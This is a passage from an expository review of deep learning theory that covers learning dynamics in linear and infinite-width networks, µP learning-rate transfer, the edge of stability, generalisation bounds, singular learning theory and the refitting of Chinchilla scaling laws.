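The factor a on the right-hand side slows the start. While a is close to zero it hardly grows, however large the error s − a, because the tiny weight in one layer multiplies the gradient of the other. Later a rises quickly and levels off near s. The time it takes to get halfway from a starting value a₀ is

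t = (τ/2s) ln((s − a₀)/a₀).

With a₀ = 0.01, a pattern of strength 4 is half learned at about 0.75τ and a pattern of strength 1 at about 2.3τ. When the strong pattern is half learned, the weak one has reached only 4% of its final value. A network with a single layer of weights instead follows τ da/dt = s − a, so it half-learns both patterns at about 0.7τ. The staggered order therefore comes from having two layers as well as from the data.

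The equation also predicts what would happen under other conditions, as Woodward requires of an explanation. Initial weights that make a₀ a hundred times smaller delay the strong pattern to about 1.3τ and the weak one to 4.6τ, so the gap between them roughly doubles. If the hidden layer has fewer neurons than there are patterns, the trained network keeps only the strongest patterns.

The solution assumes uncorrelated inputs and starting weights already aligned with the patterns. To test how much these assumptions matter, Saxe and colleagues trained networks from small random weights on 32 inputs, each paired with 1,000 features generated from a branching family tree. The solution reasonably approximated the learning curves of both a linear and a non-linear network, though they warned that its agreement with the non-linear network probably depends on the problem. The review *Neural networks*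 (2023) sets a much higher "gold standard" for understanding deep learning, an exact solution for networks of any depth on data of any structure. It also reports that deep linear networks qualitatively reproduce how children learn concepts, with broad distinctions coming before finer ones.

### Networks of infinite width

Real networks have a non-linear step, which usually makes the equations too hard to solve. One way round this is to let the width, the number of neurons in each layer, tend to infinity. Sums over many neurons behave predictably, just as the pressure of a gas is steadier than the motion of its molecules. Engineers have to make the starting weights smaller as a layer gets wider, or the sums grow out of control. How training then proceeds depends on how much smaller they make them.

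Suppose they shrink the weights in proportion to one over the square root of the width, as was long the custom. Then each weight barely moves during training, although all the small movements together change the output a great deal. Theorists call this the lazy regime. Because the weights stay so close to their starting values θ₀, a straight-line approximation describes the network throughout training:

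f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

Here ∇f lists how much the output changes with each weight. The approximation leads to a quantity called the neural tangent kernel,

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀),

which measures how far correcting the network's answer on x′ also moves its answer on x. If K is 3, the learning rate is 0.01 and the output on x′ is too low by 1, one step on the squared error (halved, to keep the slope tidy) raises the output on x by 0.03. In an ordinary network K changes as the weights move. In the lazy limit it stays fixed, so a theorist can calculate the whole course of training in advance. Given the structure of the input data, one can also predict the average error on new inputs for any function the network is asked to learn.

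The kernel describes a network that learns while its hidden activations for a given input stay almost the same as they were at random initialization. The curve detectors and name-mover heads that interpretability researchers find in trained networks could not have formed this way. Theories based on the kernel also tend to overestimate how much data a network needs.

Several theorists took the width to infinity in a different way, shrinking the weights of the last layer in proportion to one over the width itself. This forces the other weights to move further to produce the same output. In this "rich" or feature-learning regime, the hidden activations change during training and groups of neurons specialise. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment that shows both regimes in one small network, a "student" with 200 hidden neurons that learns to imitate a "teacher" with three. When the researchers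 multiply the student's output by 0.1, its weights grow and gather around the teacher's three directions. When they multiply it by 30, the loss still falls but the weights hardly move, so inspecting this student would reveal much less about how the teacher works.

Theorists now mostly agree that the feature-learning limit is the right one for studying initial training, though it is much harder to solve. The lazy limit may still apply to fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished language model to a new purpose, because some evidence suggests that the weights move little enough during it for the straight-line approximation to hold.

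Using either limit to explain a real network assumes that the real network approximates an infinite one. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis, by analogy with engineers who simulate a bending beam on a mesh and get a better answer from a finer mesh. They say that a general benefit from finite size that nothing else can provide would refute the hypothesis. In a podcast from Imbue, an AI company that supports the research, Simon said he had shown the hypothesis to hold for random feature models, whose features stay fixed. Nobody has shown it for networks that learn features.

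### Tuning a large model on a small one

The feature-learning limit has had one clear practical success, in choosing learning rates for large models. Trying several rates on the full model costs too much. Trying them on a small model is cheap, but the best rate there is usually wrong for the large one. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers of different widths with the usual settings and found that the best learning rate differed about tenfold between widths of 256 and 8,192.

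"Tensor Programs V" uses a small linear network to explain why a learning rate that works at one width can fail at a larger one. The network's output is (V·U)x, where x is the input, U and V are lists of n weights, and n is the width. The entries of U start out around 1 in size and those of V around 1/√n. One training step at a learning rate of 1 adds θU to V and θV to U, where θ depends on the error. The new output then includes the term θ(U·U)x. Since U·U is a sum of n squares, each about 1, this term is roughly 256θx at width 256 and 8,192θx at width 8,192. Dividing the learning rate by n would keep the output under control, but U would then hardly learn, because its updates are already small.

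Yang and colleagues fix this by giving each layer its own learning rate. They divide V's rate by n, multiply U's by n and start V's entries at around 1/n. The two layers' updates then each contribute a term of about θx at any width. They call the general recipe for all layers the Maximal Update Parametrization, or µP. Under µP, a learning rate has the same effect in narrow and wide networks, so the best value for a narrow network should also suit a wide one.

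Yang and colleagues tested this on the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. They searched for good settings on a model 168 times smaller, with 40 million parameters, and copied them to the large model. The search used 7% as much computation as training the large model once. The resulting model outperformed the published version across their tests and roughly matched one twice its size. Part of that gain may have other causes, since they trained the new model with more precise arithmetic than the original used, and the model they retrained as a control accidentally used a different form of attention.

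A smaller experiment on German-to-English translation is cleaner evidence. Yang and colleagues compared two methods with the same computing budget, running each search 25 times. Tuning the full-sized model directly produced a median score of 35.00, while tuning a quarter-width model under µP and copying its settings to the full-sized model produced 35.33. When they copied the settings without µP, training broke down. The gain in score is small, but the failure without µP shows that copying depends on the rescaling.

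The theory explains how the best learning rate depends on width, but engineers still have to find the rate itself by experiment on the small model. Settings that limit overfitting do not transfer in this way, and Yang and colleagues had experiments but no derivation for transfer across depth. They also point out that the method is useful only because the best learning rate settles at a modest width while the loss keeps improving as networks get wider, and that their theory does not explain this difference. Later studies suggest that a few statistics of the network settle early and largely determine the best rate.

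### The edge of stability

The learning rate also affects which weights training arrives at. The simplest case is a loss with a single weight x and constant curvature S,

L = ½Sx².

The gradient is Sx, so each step of gradient descent gives

x(t+1) = (1 − ηS) x(t).

Each step multiplies the weight by 1 − ηS, where η is the learning rate and S is the curvature, so the weight approaches the minimum at zero only if this factor lies between −1 and 1. For positive curvature, S must therefore be below 2/η, which is 200 at a learning rate of 0.01. At a curvature of 150, each step multiplies the weight by −0.5, so it overshoots zero but ends up closer to it. At 250, each step multiplies the weight by −1.5, and after ten steps it is about 58 times as far from zero as it started.

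The loss of a network with many weights has a different curvature in each direction, and researchers call the largest one the sharpness. Experiments in 2021 by Jeremy Cohen and others showed that during training on the full data set, the sharpness of a typical network climbs until it reaches 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovers there. This conflicts with the textbook explanation of why training works, which is that the sharpness stays below 2/η. In one small image model with a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness reached 200 at around step 2,900. From then on, the loss jumped up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer stretches. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

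By the calculation above, the weights ought to fly apart once the sharpness passes the limit. A later analysis by Damian, Nichani and Lee explained why they don't, by including one more term in the gradient than theorists usually keep. Suppose the weights are bouncing from side to side around a point w, and are currently a distance x away along the sharpest direction u. The gradient there is approximately

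∇L(w + xu) ≈ ∇L(w) + xSu + ½x²∇S.

The middle term changes sign whenever x does, so it drives the bouncing and averages out. The last term depends on x², so its sign stays the same and it moves the weights slightly towards lower sharpness at every step. This push gets stronger as the bouncing gets wider. Once the sharpness drops below 2/η, the bouncing dies down and the sharpness starts to climb again. Training therefore converges because this feedback limits the sharpness, not because the sharpness happened to be low. Nobody has fully explained why the sharpness climbs.

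Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, turned this into a theory of the whole path of training. They averaged out the bouncing and kept only its lasting effect. When there is one unstable direction, the smoothed path follows

dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S], with σ² = −2(∇S · ∇L)/|∇S|².

The quantity σ² is the average squared size of the bounces. Only one value of σ² holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η, and the formula for σ² comes from solving for that value. The theory therefore has no constant to fit to the data, and it can also be checked against the bounces seen in real training.

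The researchers ran the smoothed equation alongside real training for six architectures, including a transformer, on a subset of a standard image collection and on a sorting task. The predicted weights generally stayed close to the actual ones, much closer than those predicted by the simpler theory without the sharpness term. The equation also predicted the average loss curve and the size of the bounces. This is a demanding test because a network's weights could drift from the prediction in a huge number of directions.

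The derivation is informal. The smoothed path matches real training less closely as the learning rate grows, and the match often breaks down in networks that use ReLU as their non-linear step. The match is also usually worse for the loss that language models use than for squared error. The theory covers only training on the full data set at every step, whereas engineers nearly always use small random batches. The smoothed path takes so much computation that Cohen and colleagues could calculate it only for small networks. They expect the theory to hold at larger scale because others have seen the same bouncing there.

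Within those limits, the theory explains what the learning rate does. A higher rate moves the weights faster and also lowers the maximum sharpness of the regions they can enter. Cohen and colleagues found a similar effect in RMSProp, which adjusts the step size for each weight and is closely related to the method commonly used to train language models. When they removed the push towards lower curvature from their equation for RMSProp, it predicted that training would enter sharper regions, take smaller steps and reduce the loss more slowly. The push therefore speeds up training, even though it adds a constraint.

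### Does any of this reach language models?

One objection is that these results concern linear networks, infinite networks and small networks trained in an unusual way, and do not explain large language models. Simon and colleagues accept that working up to language models will take considerable time, but reply that engineers can already use "local theories", each of which covers one part of a system. Their examples are scaling laws, rules for transferring hyperparameters, training methods designed with the help of theory, and methods based on the neural tangent kernel for tracing a model's output to particular training examples.

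These examples do not support the reply equally well. Scaling laws are fitted to measurements, and no theory can yet reliably derive their exponents. Hyperparameter transfer is the strongest case, because theorists worked out the rescaling from the equations of training before engineers used it on a language model with billions of parameters. Simon told Imbue that companies used it widely in the period of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and that it now shapes how they think about scaling up. Engineers can use it to choose a learning rate, but it does not predict what the trained model will do. The tracing methods come closer to explaining behaviour. For example, they could help show whether a model that answers "83" to "47 + 36" relied on a page that contained the sum.

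Simon and colleagues do not expect their theory to explain by itself what a model's features stand for. They leave that question to interpretability research, which they compare to biology, while comparing their own theory to physics. Learning mechanics would still have to explain why training on certain text produces a network that adds, and the main obstacle is the data. Saxe and colleagues could calculate the strength of every pattern in their 32 examples, and from that the order in which the patterns would be learned, but nobody can yet do the same for the text that language models learn from. Some critics say the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of learning, and Simon and colleagues answer that it needs both. Daniel Kunin, who led the 2026 paper with Simon, told Imbue that data is probably the most important part of the problem, and that theorists sometimes leave it until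 last.

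## Explaining behaviour by theories of generalisation

The equations of training describe how the weights change, but outside special cases such as the lazy limit, they do not explain why the final weights should also work well on inputs that were not used in training. Statisticians were studying this problem long before deep learning. Their usual answer is a generalisation bound, an upper limit on the error on new inputs, calculated from the training data and a measure of the model's complexity.

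### What a generalisation bound says

One of the simplest bounds appears in a paper by Wilson (2025), *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. Let h be the trained network, n the number of independent training examples, R̂(h) its error rate on them and R(h) its error rate on new inputs from the same source. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

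The theorist gives each possible network h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, and the weights add up to at most 1. A single network fixed in advance would seldom perform much better on n examples than it would on average. But training chooses among a huge number of networks, and some of them will perform well on those examples by luck. The term ln(1/P(h)) accounts for this choice.

Textbook bounds weight every candidate equally, so P(h) is one divided by the number of candidates. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) shows how the weighted formula reduces to the textbook one in that case. For a network with 1.65 million weights of 32 bits each, trained on 50,000 images, ln(1/P(h)) is about 37 million and the square root is about 19. The resulting upper bound on the error rate is about 1,900%. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because an error rate can never exceed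 100%.

Theorists had subtler measures than counting candidate models. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that a class of models can fit however those examples are labelled. Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can fit random labels. If large networks had been bad at fitting arbitrary labels, these measures could have explained why they generalise.

### The random-label experiment

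In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every training label in standard image collections with a random one and trained ordinary networks on the result. The table gives their figures for training without regularisers, which are techniques for discouraging overfitting.

| Network and images | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
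|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Plain three-layer network, CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 52.39% |
| Plain three-layer network, CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 10.48% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet (1,000 classes) | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Networks trained on random labels did no better than guessing on test images, because the labels had no relation to the images. But the networks fitted the training labels almost perfectly, with the same training settings and only a few times as many steps as the true labels took. They could also fit images made of random noise. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n inputs of d numbers each. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, that is about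 103,000 weights, far fewer than the 1.65 million in the small Inception network.

Rademacher complexity is therefore at or near its maximum for these networks, and any bound built on it is vacuous. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that we can't avoid this problem by assuming that training only reaches the simple networks in the class, because a learner restricted to those networks would have failed to fit the random labels. Regularisers cannot fully explain generalisation either. Switching them all off lowered test accuracy on the true labels by about 3 percentage points for the small Inception network and about 18 for Inception V3.

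The experiment changed only the labels, so the size of the network, its architecture and the training method cannot by themselves explain why it generalises. An explanation has to refer to what the network learned from these particular data.

### Charging less for simple networks

The formula above permits unequal weights, which opens a way out. Suppose the theorist halves P(h) for every extra bit in the shortest description of h. Nobody can compute the shortest description, but any compressed file of C bits gives an upper limit:

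ln(1/P(h)) ≤ C ln 2 + 2 ln C.

If a network trained on 50,000 images compresses to 2,000 bits, the square root is about 0.12 (taking δ as 5%), so its error on new images is at most 12 percentage points above its training error. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels from ten classes cannot compress this far, because the labels alone take about 166,000 bits. The square root then exceeds 1 and the bound is vacuous, as it should be for a network whose predictions on new images are no better than chance. A complexity measure can distinguish these two cases if it applies to the trained network rather than to the whole class of networks it came from.

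PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") refine the idea by applying the penalty to a whole spread of networks. The penalty is smaller if many networks near the trained one would do just as well. Wilson reports that in 2022 researchers used such methods to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error below 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a model with millions of weights.

Wilson concludes that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". On this view, models generalise well when they are very flexible but favour simple solutions. For example, a polynomial with 150 powers of x, with larger penalties on the coefficients of higher powers, fits a straight line to points that lie on one, but can also pass through every point of pure noise. Wilson's view is also supported by a Gaussian process, a statistical model much older than modern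 deep learning. When Zhang and colleagues' experiment of randomising only some of the labels is repeated with this model, its accuracy declines gradually as more labels are randomised, as a neural network's does.

This answers the claim that neural networks break the rules of statistics. It doesn't explain the harder problem of why training finds compressible networks when incompressible ones fit the data equally well. In the polynomial example, the penalty was explicit. For neural networks, Wilson suggests that solutions that generalise take up far more of the space of possible weights than solutions that overfit, and that adding weights increases the imbalance. Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until they found a network with low loss, which generalised about as well as trained ones. But Wilson calls the stronger preference for simplicity in larger models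 an open question.

### Bounds for language models

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first useful bounds for large language models, including some with over 800 million weights. The bounds treated each document as one example. Because there are far fewer documents than weights, the researchers had to compress the models so much that the output became ungrammatical.

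Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead, using a theorem that allows each token to depend on those before it. They applied it to Meta's LLaMA2 models, stored at 2 bits per weight, and 1.2 trillion tokens of text. For the 7-billion-weight model, the token it ranks first is wrong at most 47.5% of the time. For the 70-billion-weight model the limit is 58.3%, and for random guessing it is 99.99%. The larger model has a higher limit than the smaller one because its compressed file is ten times as big for the same text, not because it is worse at the task. The square-root term therefore adds roughly 20 percentage points to its limit and 6 to the smaller model's.

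This result would mean little if a simple table of word frequencies could match it, so Lotfi and colleagues calculated the same kind of bound for tables that predict each token from the one before. The best table had a bound of 10.5 bits per token, compared with 7.6 for a compressed GPT-2 small (lower is better).

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, let the training text grow with the model, at about 20 tokens per weight, as developers do when they want the lowest loss for their computing budget. The bound then improves with size, because rounding off the weights harms larger models less and their loss varies less from token to token. In a typical case, with a training loss of about 2 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the bound allows a loss of up to about 3.8 nats on new text. A model with a loss of 2 nats typically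 gives the right token a probability of about 14%, compared with 2% at 3.8 nats and 0.002% for random guessing over 50,000 tokens. The real gap between training loss and loss on new text is tiny, so the bound, though valid, is very loose.

*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) makes the same point about neural networks in general: testing a network on data held back from training gives a much more precise estimate of its performance than a bound does. Bounds are tighter for narrower tasks. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) obtains tighter bounds for models that grade outputs. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers models that receive further training on problems whose answers a program can check, and its bounds penalise only the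 change that this training makes to the weights.

These bounds have three limits as explanations. Many of them describe a compressed copy of the model, and *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification to the trained models* (2025) doubts that they carry over to the original. The token-based bounds of Lotfi and Finzi cover new continuations of contexts in the data, but not new contexts. All the bounds also take the network's low complexity as a measured fact. Finzi and colleagues estimated from loss curves that the information in a model grows only with about the square root of its size, but they say this does not explain why the complexity is low. Simon and colleagues want their theory of training to predict the average case accurately instead of giving worst-case guarantees like these.

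### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed from 2001 onwards, is an attempt to explain why training favours simple solutions. It describes an idealised Bayesian learner that starts with a probability for every setting of the weights (the prior) and, with each example, raises the probability of the settings that predicted it well. After many examples, the share of probability in a region of weights depends on how well the best setting there fits the data and on how many nearby settings fit almost as well.

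Many settings of a neural network's weights are equivalent. In the two-layer linear network of Saxe and colleagues, only the product pq matters, so doubling p and halving q leaves the output unchanged. If a neuron never fires, the weights leading out of it can take any value without affecting the output. Statisticians call models with such redundancy singular, and call a solution degenerate when many small changes to its weights leave the loss unchanged.

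Watanabe's theory measures degeneracy with a number λ, the learning coefficient. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. In the simplest cases

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ.

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two weights. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², then λ is 1, and halving the tolerance halves the area of weights that meet it. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, then λ is ¼, and halving the tolerance leaves 84% of the area. So λ is roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the tolerance halves, and a lower λ means a simpler solution. In an ordinary statistical model, λ is always half the number of weights. In a singular model, it can be much less, and it depends on both the data and the model.

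The learner's probability concentrates in the region with the lowest free energy, which for large n is approximately

F = nL + λ ln n,

where L is the loss of the best solution in the region. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 5, and solution B has a loss of 0.09 and a λ of 50. B fits better but needs much more precise weights. The two free energies are equal when 0.01n = 45 ln n, which happens at about 49,000 examples. Below that number the learner prefers A, and above it B. The change is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on F. If one ignores the formula's smaller terms, A is about 90 times as probable as B at 500 examples before the crossing, and B about 90 times as probable as A at 500 after it. The theory therefore predicts that a learner with steadily growing data will sometimes switch suddenly from a simple solution to a more accurate and more complex one.

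The same number also determines how well a Bayesian learner generalises. For large n, its expected loss on new data exceeds the best achievable loss by about λ/n. With a billion training examples, this excess would be 0.5 for an ordinary model with a billion weights and 0.005 for a singular model of the same size with a λ of 5 million. In a talk called *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) says that this "solves" (the quotation marks are Hoogland's) the problem of generalisation for Bayesian learners when new inputs come from the same source as the training data. Hoogland works at Timaeus, a research organisation that applies the theory to AI safety.

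### Estimating the local learning coefficient

Theorists can calculate λ exactly for only a few kinds of model. Lau and colleagues defined a version for the neighbourhood of one trained network, the local learning coefficient, and a way to estimate it. One starts from the trained weights w* and takes many small training steps with random noise added, while a penalty γ pulls the weights back towards w*. Along the way one records the loss. The estimate is

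λ̂ = (n / ln n) × (average loss along the way − loss at w*).

With 50,000 examples, the multiplier is about 4,600. If the wandering raises the loss from 0.100 to 0.110 on average, λ̂ is about 46. If the surroundings are flat in more directions and the average loss rises only to 0.101, λ̂ is about 5.

Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, where the true values are known from theory, and the estimates matched them. Ordinary networks have no known value to check against, so only comparisons between similar networks are very informative. The estimate also depends on settings, including how wide a neighbourhood one chooses to measure (*Almost Bayesian*, 2025). *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions in modern neural networks* (2025) applies the method to grokking (a late jump from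 memorising to generalising) and reports that the sampler needed tuning to stay numerically stable.

### Stages in the training of small language models

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a language model with about 3 million weights. The coefficient rose and fell, with short plateaus in between. They used the plateaus to divide training into five stages before looking at what the model was doing.

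The local learning coefficient was used to divide the training of a transformer language model into stages. In the first stage, the model learned which token tends to follow which. In the second, it learned common longer phrases and began to use the position of each token. In the third, it formed heads that attend to the previous token, and in the fourth, it formed induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. The model then became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Retraining from different random weights gave similar stages. In a second, smaller transformer, trained on regression problems, standard measures of curvature did not show the stage boundaries that the coefficient did.

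They drew the boundaries first, so the match is not circular. Still, they could choose among many measurements of the model, some of which would probably change during any long stretch of training. Hoogland and colleagues call their evidence for a link between degeneracy and development preliminary. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) adds detail by measuring each attention head separately. The heads' curves start out alike and then diverge, with a distinct shape for each type of head.

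### From training data to internal structure

Since 2025 Timaeus has tried to establish which data produce which structures. Its main tool is the susceptibility, which measures how much some property of the model would change if the training data shifted slightly. Researchers estimate it without retraining by sampling weights close to the trained ones, as they do for the coefficient, and measuring which quantities rise and fall together. If the losses on two examples do so, the examples probably rely on the same weights. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) uses this method to estimate which training examples affected a given output. Hoogland's talk shows a map of photographs built from such measurements, in which snakes, birds and sea mammals form separate groups.

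Letting the weights of only one attention head vary at a time produces a table of examples against heads. Hoogland describes breaking this table down into its main patterns for a small language model. One pattern separated the heads of the induction circuit from the rest and was associated with repeated sequences, so the procedure found both a circuit and the kind of text it handles. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) does something similar for kinds of token, and its theory predicts that susceptibility to a pattern stays near zero until the model has developed structure for it. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) makes the related prediction that the influence of an example peaks at the transitions between stages.

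*Patterning* (2026) provides the strongest evidence because it tested the effect of changing the training data. It used the susceptibilities of a small language model to work out which training text to emphasise, then retrained the model on the adjusted mixture. Giving repeated sequences more weight made induction heads form earlier and become stronger, while giving these sequences less weight delayed the heads, and suppressing the sequences prevented the circuit from forming. The main contribution is that the calculation identified the relevant text from the trained network, since a model can be expected to learn less about repetition from text that contains less of it. In November, *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) extended this work to much larger models.

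Hoogland hopes to extend the method to out-of-distribution inputs by treating them as a series of corrections to the training distribution. Susceptibility is the first correction, and it is reliable only for small shifts. Nobody knows how many corrections it would take to handle a large shift, such as the one from training text to a situation the developers did not anticipate.

### Gradient descent is not Bayesian updating

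All this theory describes a Bayesian learner, which weighs every possible setting of a network's parameters at once, but engineers train networks by following the gradient from one starting point. The n in the free energy is the number of examples, whereas a training curve is plotted against steps, and gradient descent keeps changing the parameters even when n is fixed.

Hoogland concedes the gap between Bayesian learning and ordinary training. He treats the Bayesian learner as a model whose predictions researchers must test on networks trained in the usual way. Some tests have supported the model. Hoogland and colleagues cite a 2023 study of small autoencoders (networks that compress their input and rebuild it) in which Bayesian inference and gradient descent both jumped between ways of encoding the data, and the estimated coefficient changed suddenly with each jump. The experiments in which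 random guessing found networks that generalise also suggest that the volume of good solutions matters more than how training reaches them.

Other evidence shows that the path training takes also matters. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum (the tendency of each step to continue in the direction of earlier ones). Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to a lower coefficient and better test accuracy, even where the training loss had reached zero. This supports the idea that simpler solutions generalise better. But the free energy has no term for the learning rate, so it cannot be used to predict which of these solutions training will reach.

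The equations of Saxe and colleagues also produce sudden learning in a fixed order, with no Bayesian learner involved, so observing stages does not settle which account is right. The two accounts differ on the effect of the starting weights. Smaller starting weights delay each stage in Saxe's equations and widen the gaps between stages, while in Watanabe's formula the choice of prior affects only the smaller terms. Retraining the small language model on the same data with starting weights of several sizes could show whether the boundaries between its stages move.

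## Predicting behaviour from scaling trends

Bounds and learning coefficients describe a network that has already been trained, but a company deciding whether to pay for a much larger model wants to know beforehand how good it will be. Forecasters estimate this by measuring many smaller or earlier models, fitting a curve to the results and extending it. Extending a curve is only a way to predict what a future model will do. It cannot show why a model wrote "83" after "47 + 36 =", how it adds, or why training gave it that ability.

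The case for the approach is its record of predictions. Since 2020, companies have used fitted formulas to predict how much enlarging a model would reduce its loss, and have based spending on those predictions. Nobody predicted these improvements from circuits, the equations of training or the geometry of the loss. Even Simon and colleagues, who want to build a theory of deep learning, write that theory "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". They compare scaling laws to Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which astronomers used for decades before Newton derived them from gravity. On this view, planners cannot wait for a mechanism and do not need one as long as the formulas keep holding.

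### How the advice on data changed

In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on data sets of many sizes. On each task the error fell roughly as a power of the amount of data. With a scaling exponent of 0.1, for example, every tenfold increase in data multiplies the error by 10^−0.1, or about 0.79.

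Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2020 that the loss of language models follows power laws too, in the number of weights N, the number of training tokens D and the amount of computation C. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of computation, a larger model has to learn from less text. Kaplan's fits implied that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of text as C^0.27, so a company with a hundred times the computation should build a model about 29 times as large and train it on about 3.5 times as much text. Developers made similar choices. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher learned from only one or two tokens per weight, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

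In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that model size and training text should grow at the same rate, so with 100 times the compute, a model should have ten times as many weights and train on ten times as many tokens. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, their result differs from that of Kaplan's team because Kaplan's team extrapolated from early training, before the models converged, which made large models with few training steps look better than they were.

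Hoffmann's team tested the new advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher had used a similar amount of computation to train 280 billion weights on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Kaplan's curves had fitted their own data well but still led to bad advice about larger models.

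### Working the formula

Hoffmann and colleagues reached their conclusion in several ways, one of which was to fit a formula to the final loss of their models:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited text. The other terms are the penalties for finite size and finite data. With Hoffmann's fitted values, rounded, the formula reads

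L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

For Chinchilla, N is 7 × 10¹⁰ and N^0.34 is about 4,870, so the size penalty is 406.4/4,870, or 0.083. D is 1.4 × 10¹² and D^0.28 is about 2,520, which gives a data penalty of 0.163. The predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94 nats per token.

The same sum for Gopher comes to 1.99. Its size penalty is 0.03 lower because it has more weights, but its data penalty is 0.09 higher because it was trained on less text.

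The formula also yields the best split of a budget. Replacing D with C/6N leaves a function of N alone, in which a larger model shrinks one penalty and enlarges the other. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out the derivation. Setting the slope to zero gives

N = G (C/6)^(β/(α+β)), with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

If α and β are equal, N and D both grow as the square root of the budget, and the best number of tokens per weight stays the same at every scale. Developers usually assume this number is about 20. Many use far more, because a small model trained on a lot of text costs less to run than a large one with the same loss.

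*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) calculates how much computing power Kaplan's split between model size and training data wastes if Hoffmann's formula is right. It expresses the waste as the factor by which better allocation would multiply effective computing power. When the amount of computing power is very large, this factor is approximately a power of that amount.

### Mistakes in the fit

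Hoffmann's fitted exponents were unequal, though, at 0.3392 and 0.2849 before rounding. With these values, the equation above gives about 41 billion weights and 2.4 trillion tokens for Chinchilla's budget, or nearly 60 tokens per weight instead of 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* and found it inconsistent with both their own refit and the other methods in Hoffmann's paper.

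They also argued that Hoffmann had stated the result with implausible precision, which Hoffmann's team acknowledged. The best model size grows as the compute budget raised to the power β/(α+β), and Hoffmann gave this exponent a confidence interval about 0.001 wide. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) later recovered 115 data points from the published graph, repeated the fit and got an interval about 0.045 wide. The central estimate remained 0.50, so the advice to scale model size and data together still held.

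*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) gives another fit of the same formula:

L = 1.8172 + 477.82/N^0.3473 + 2143.62/D^0.3672.

This version predicts a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla. For the same budget, it gives an optimum of about 74 billion weights and 1.3 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per weight, which is close to both what Hoffmann's team built and the rule of thumb.

The two formulas' predicted losses differ by only 0.03 to 0.05, but the gap grows for larger models trained on more text. For a model with ten times Chinchilla's weights and ten times its text, Hoffmann's formula predicts a loss of about 1.81, while the later fit predicts 1.89. Hoffmann's prediction is even below the later fit's floor of 1.82, the lowest loss it allows for any amount of size or data. The experiments used for the fits cannot easily distinguish the two formulas, because the loss changes little near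 the best split between model size and data. By Hoffmann's unrounded formula, moving from 70 billion weights to the recommended 41 billion lowers the loss by only 0.003.

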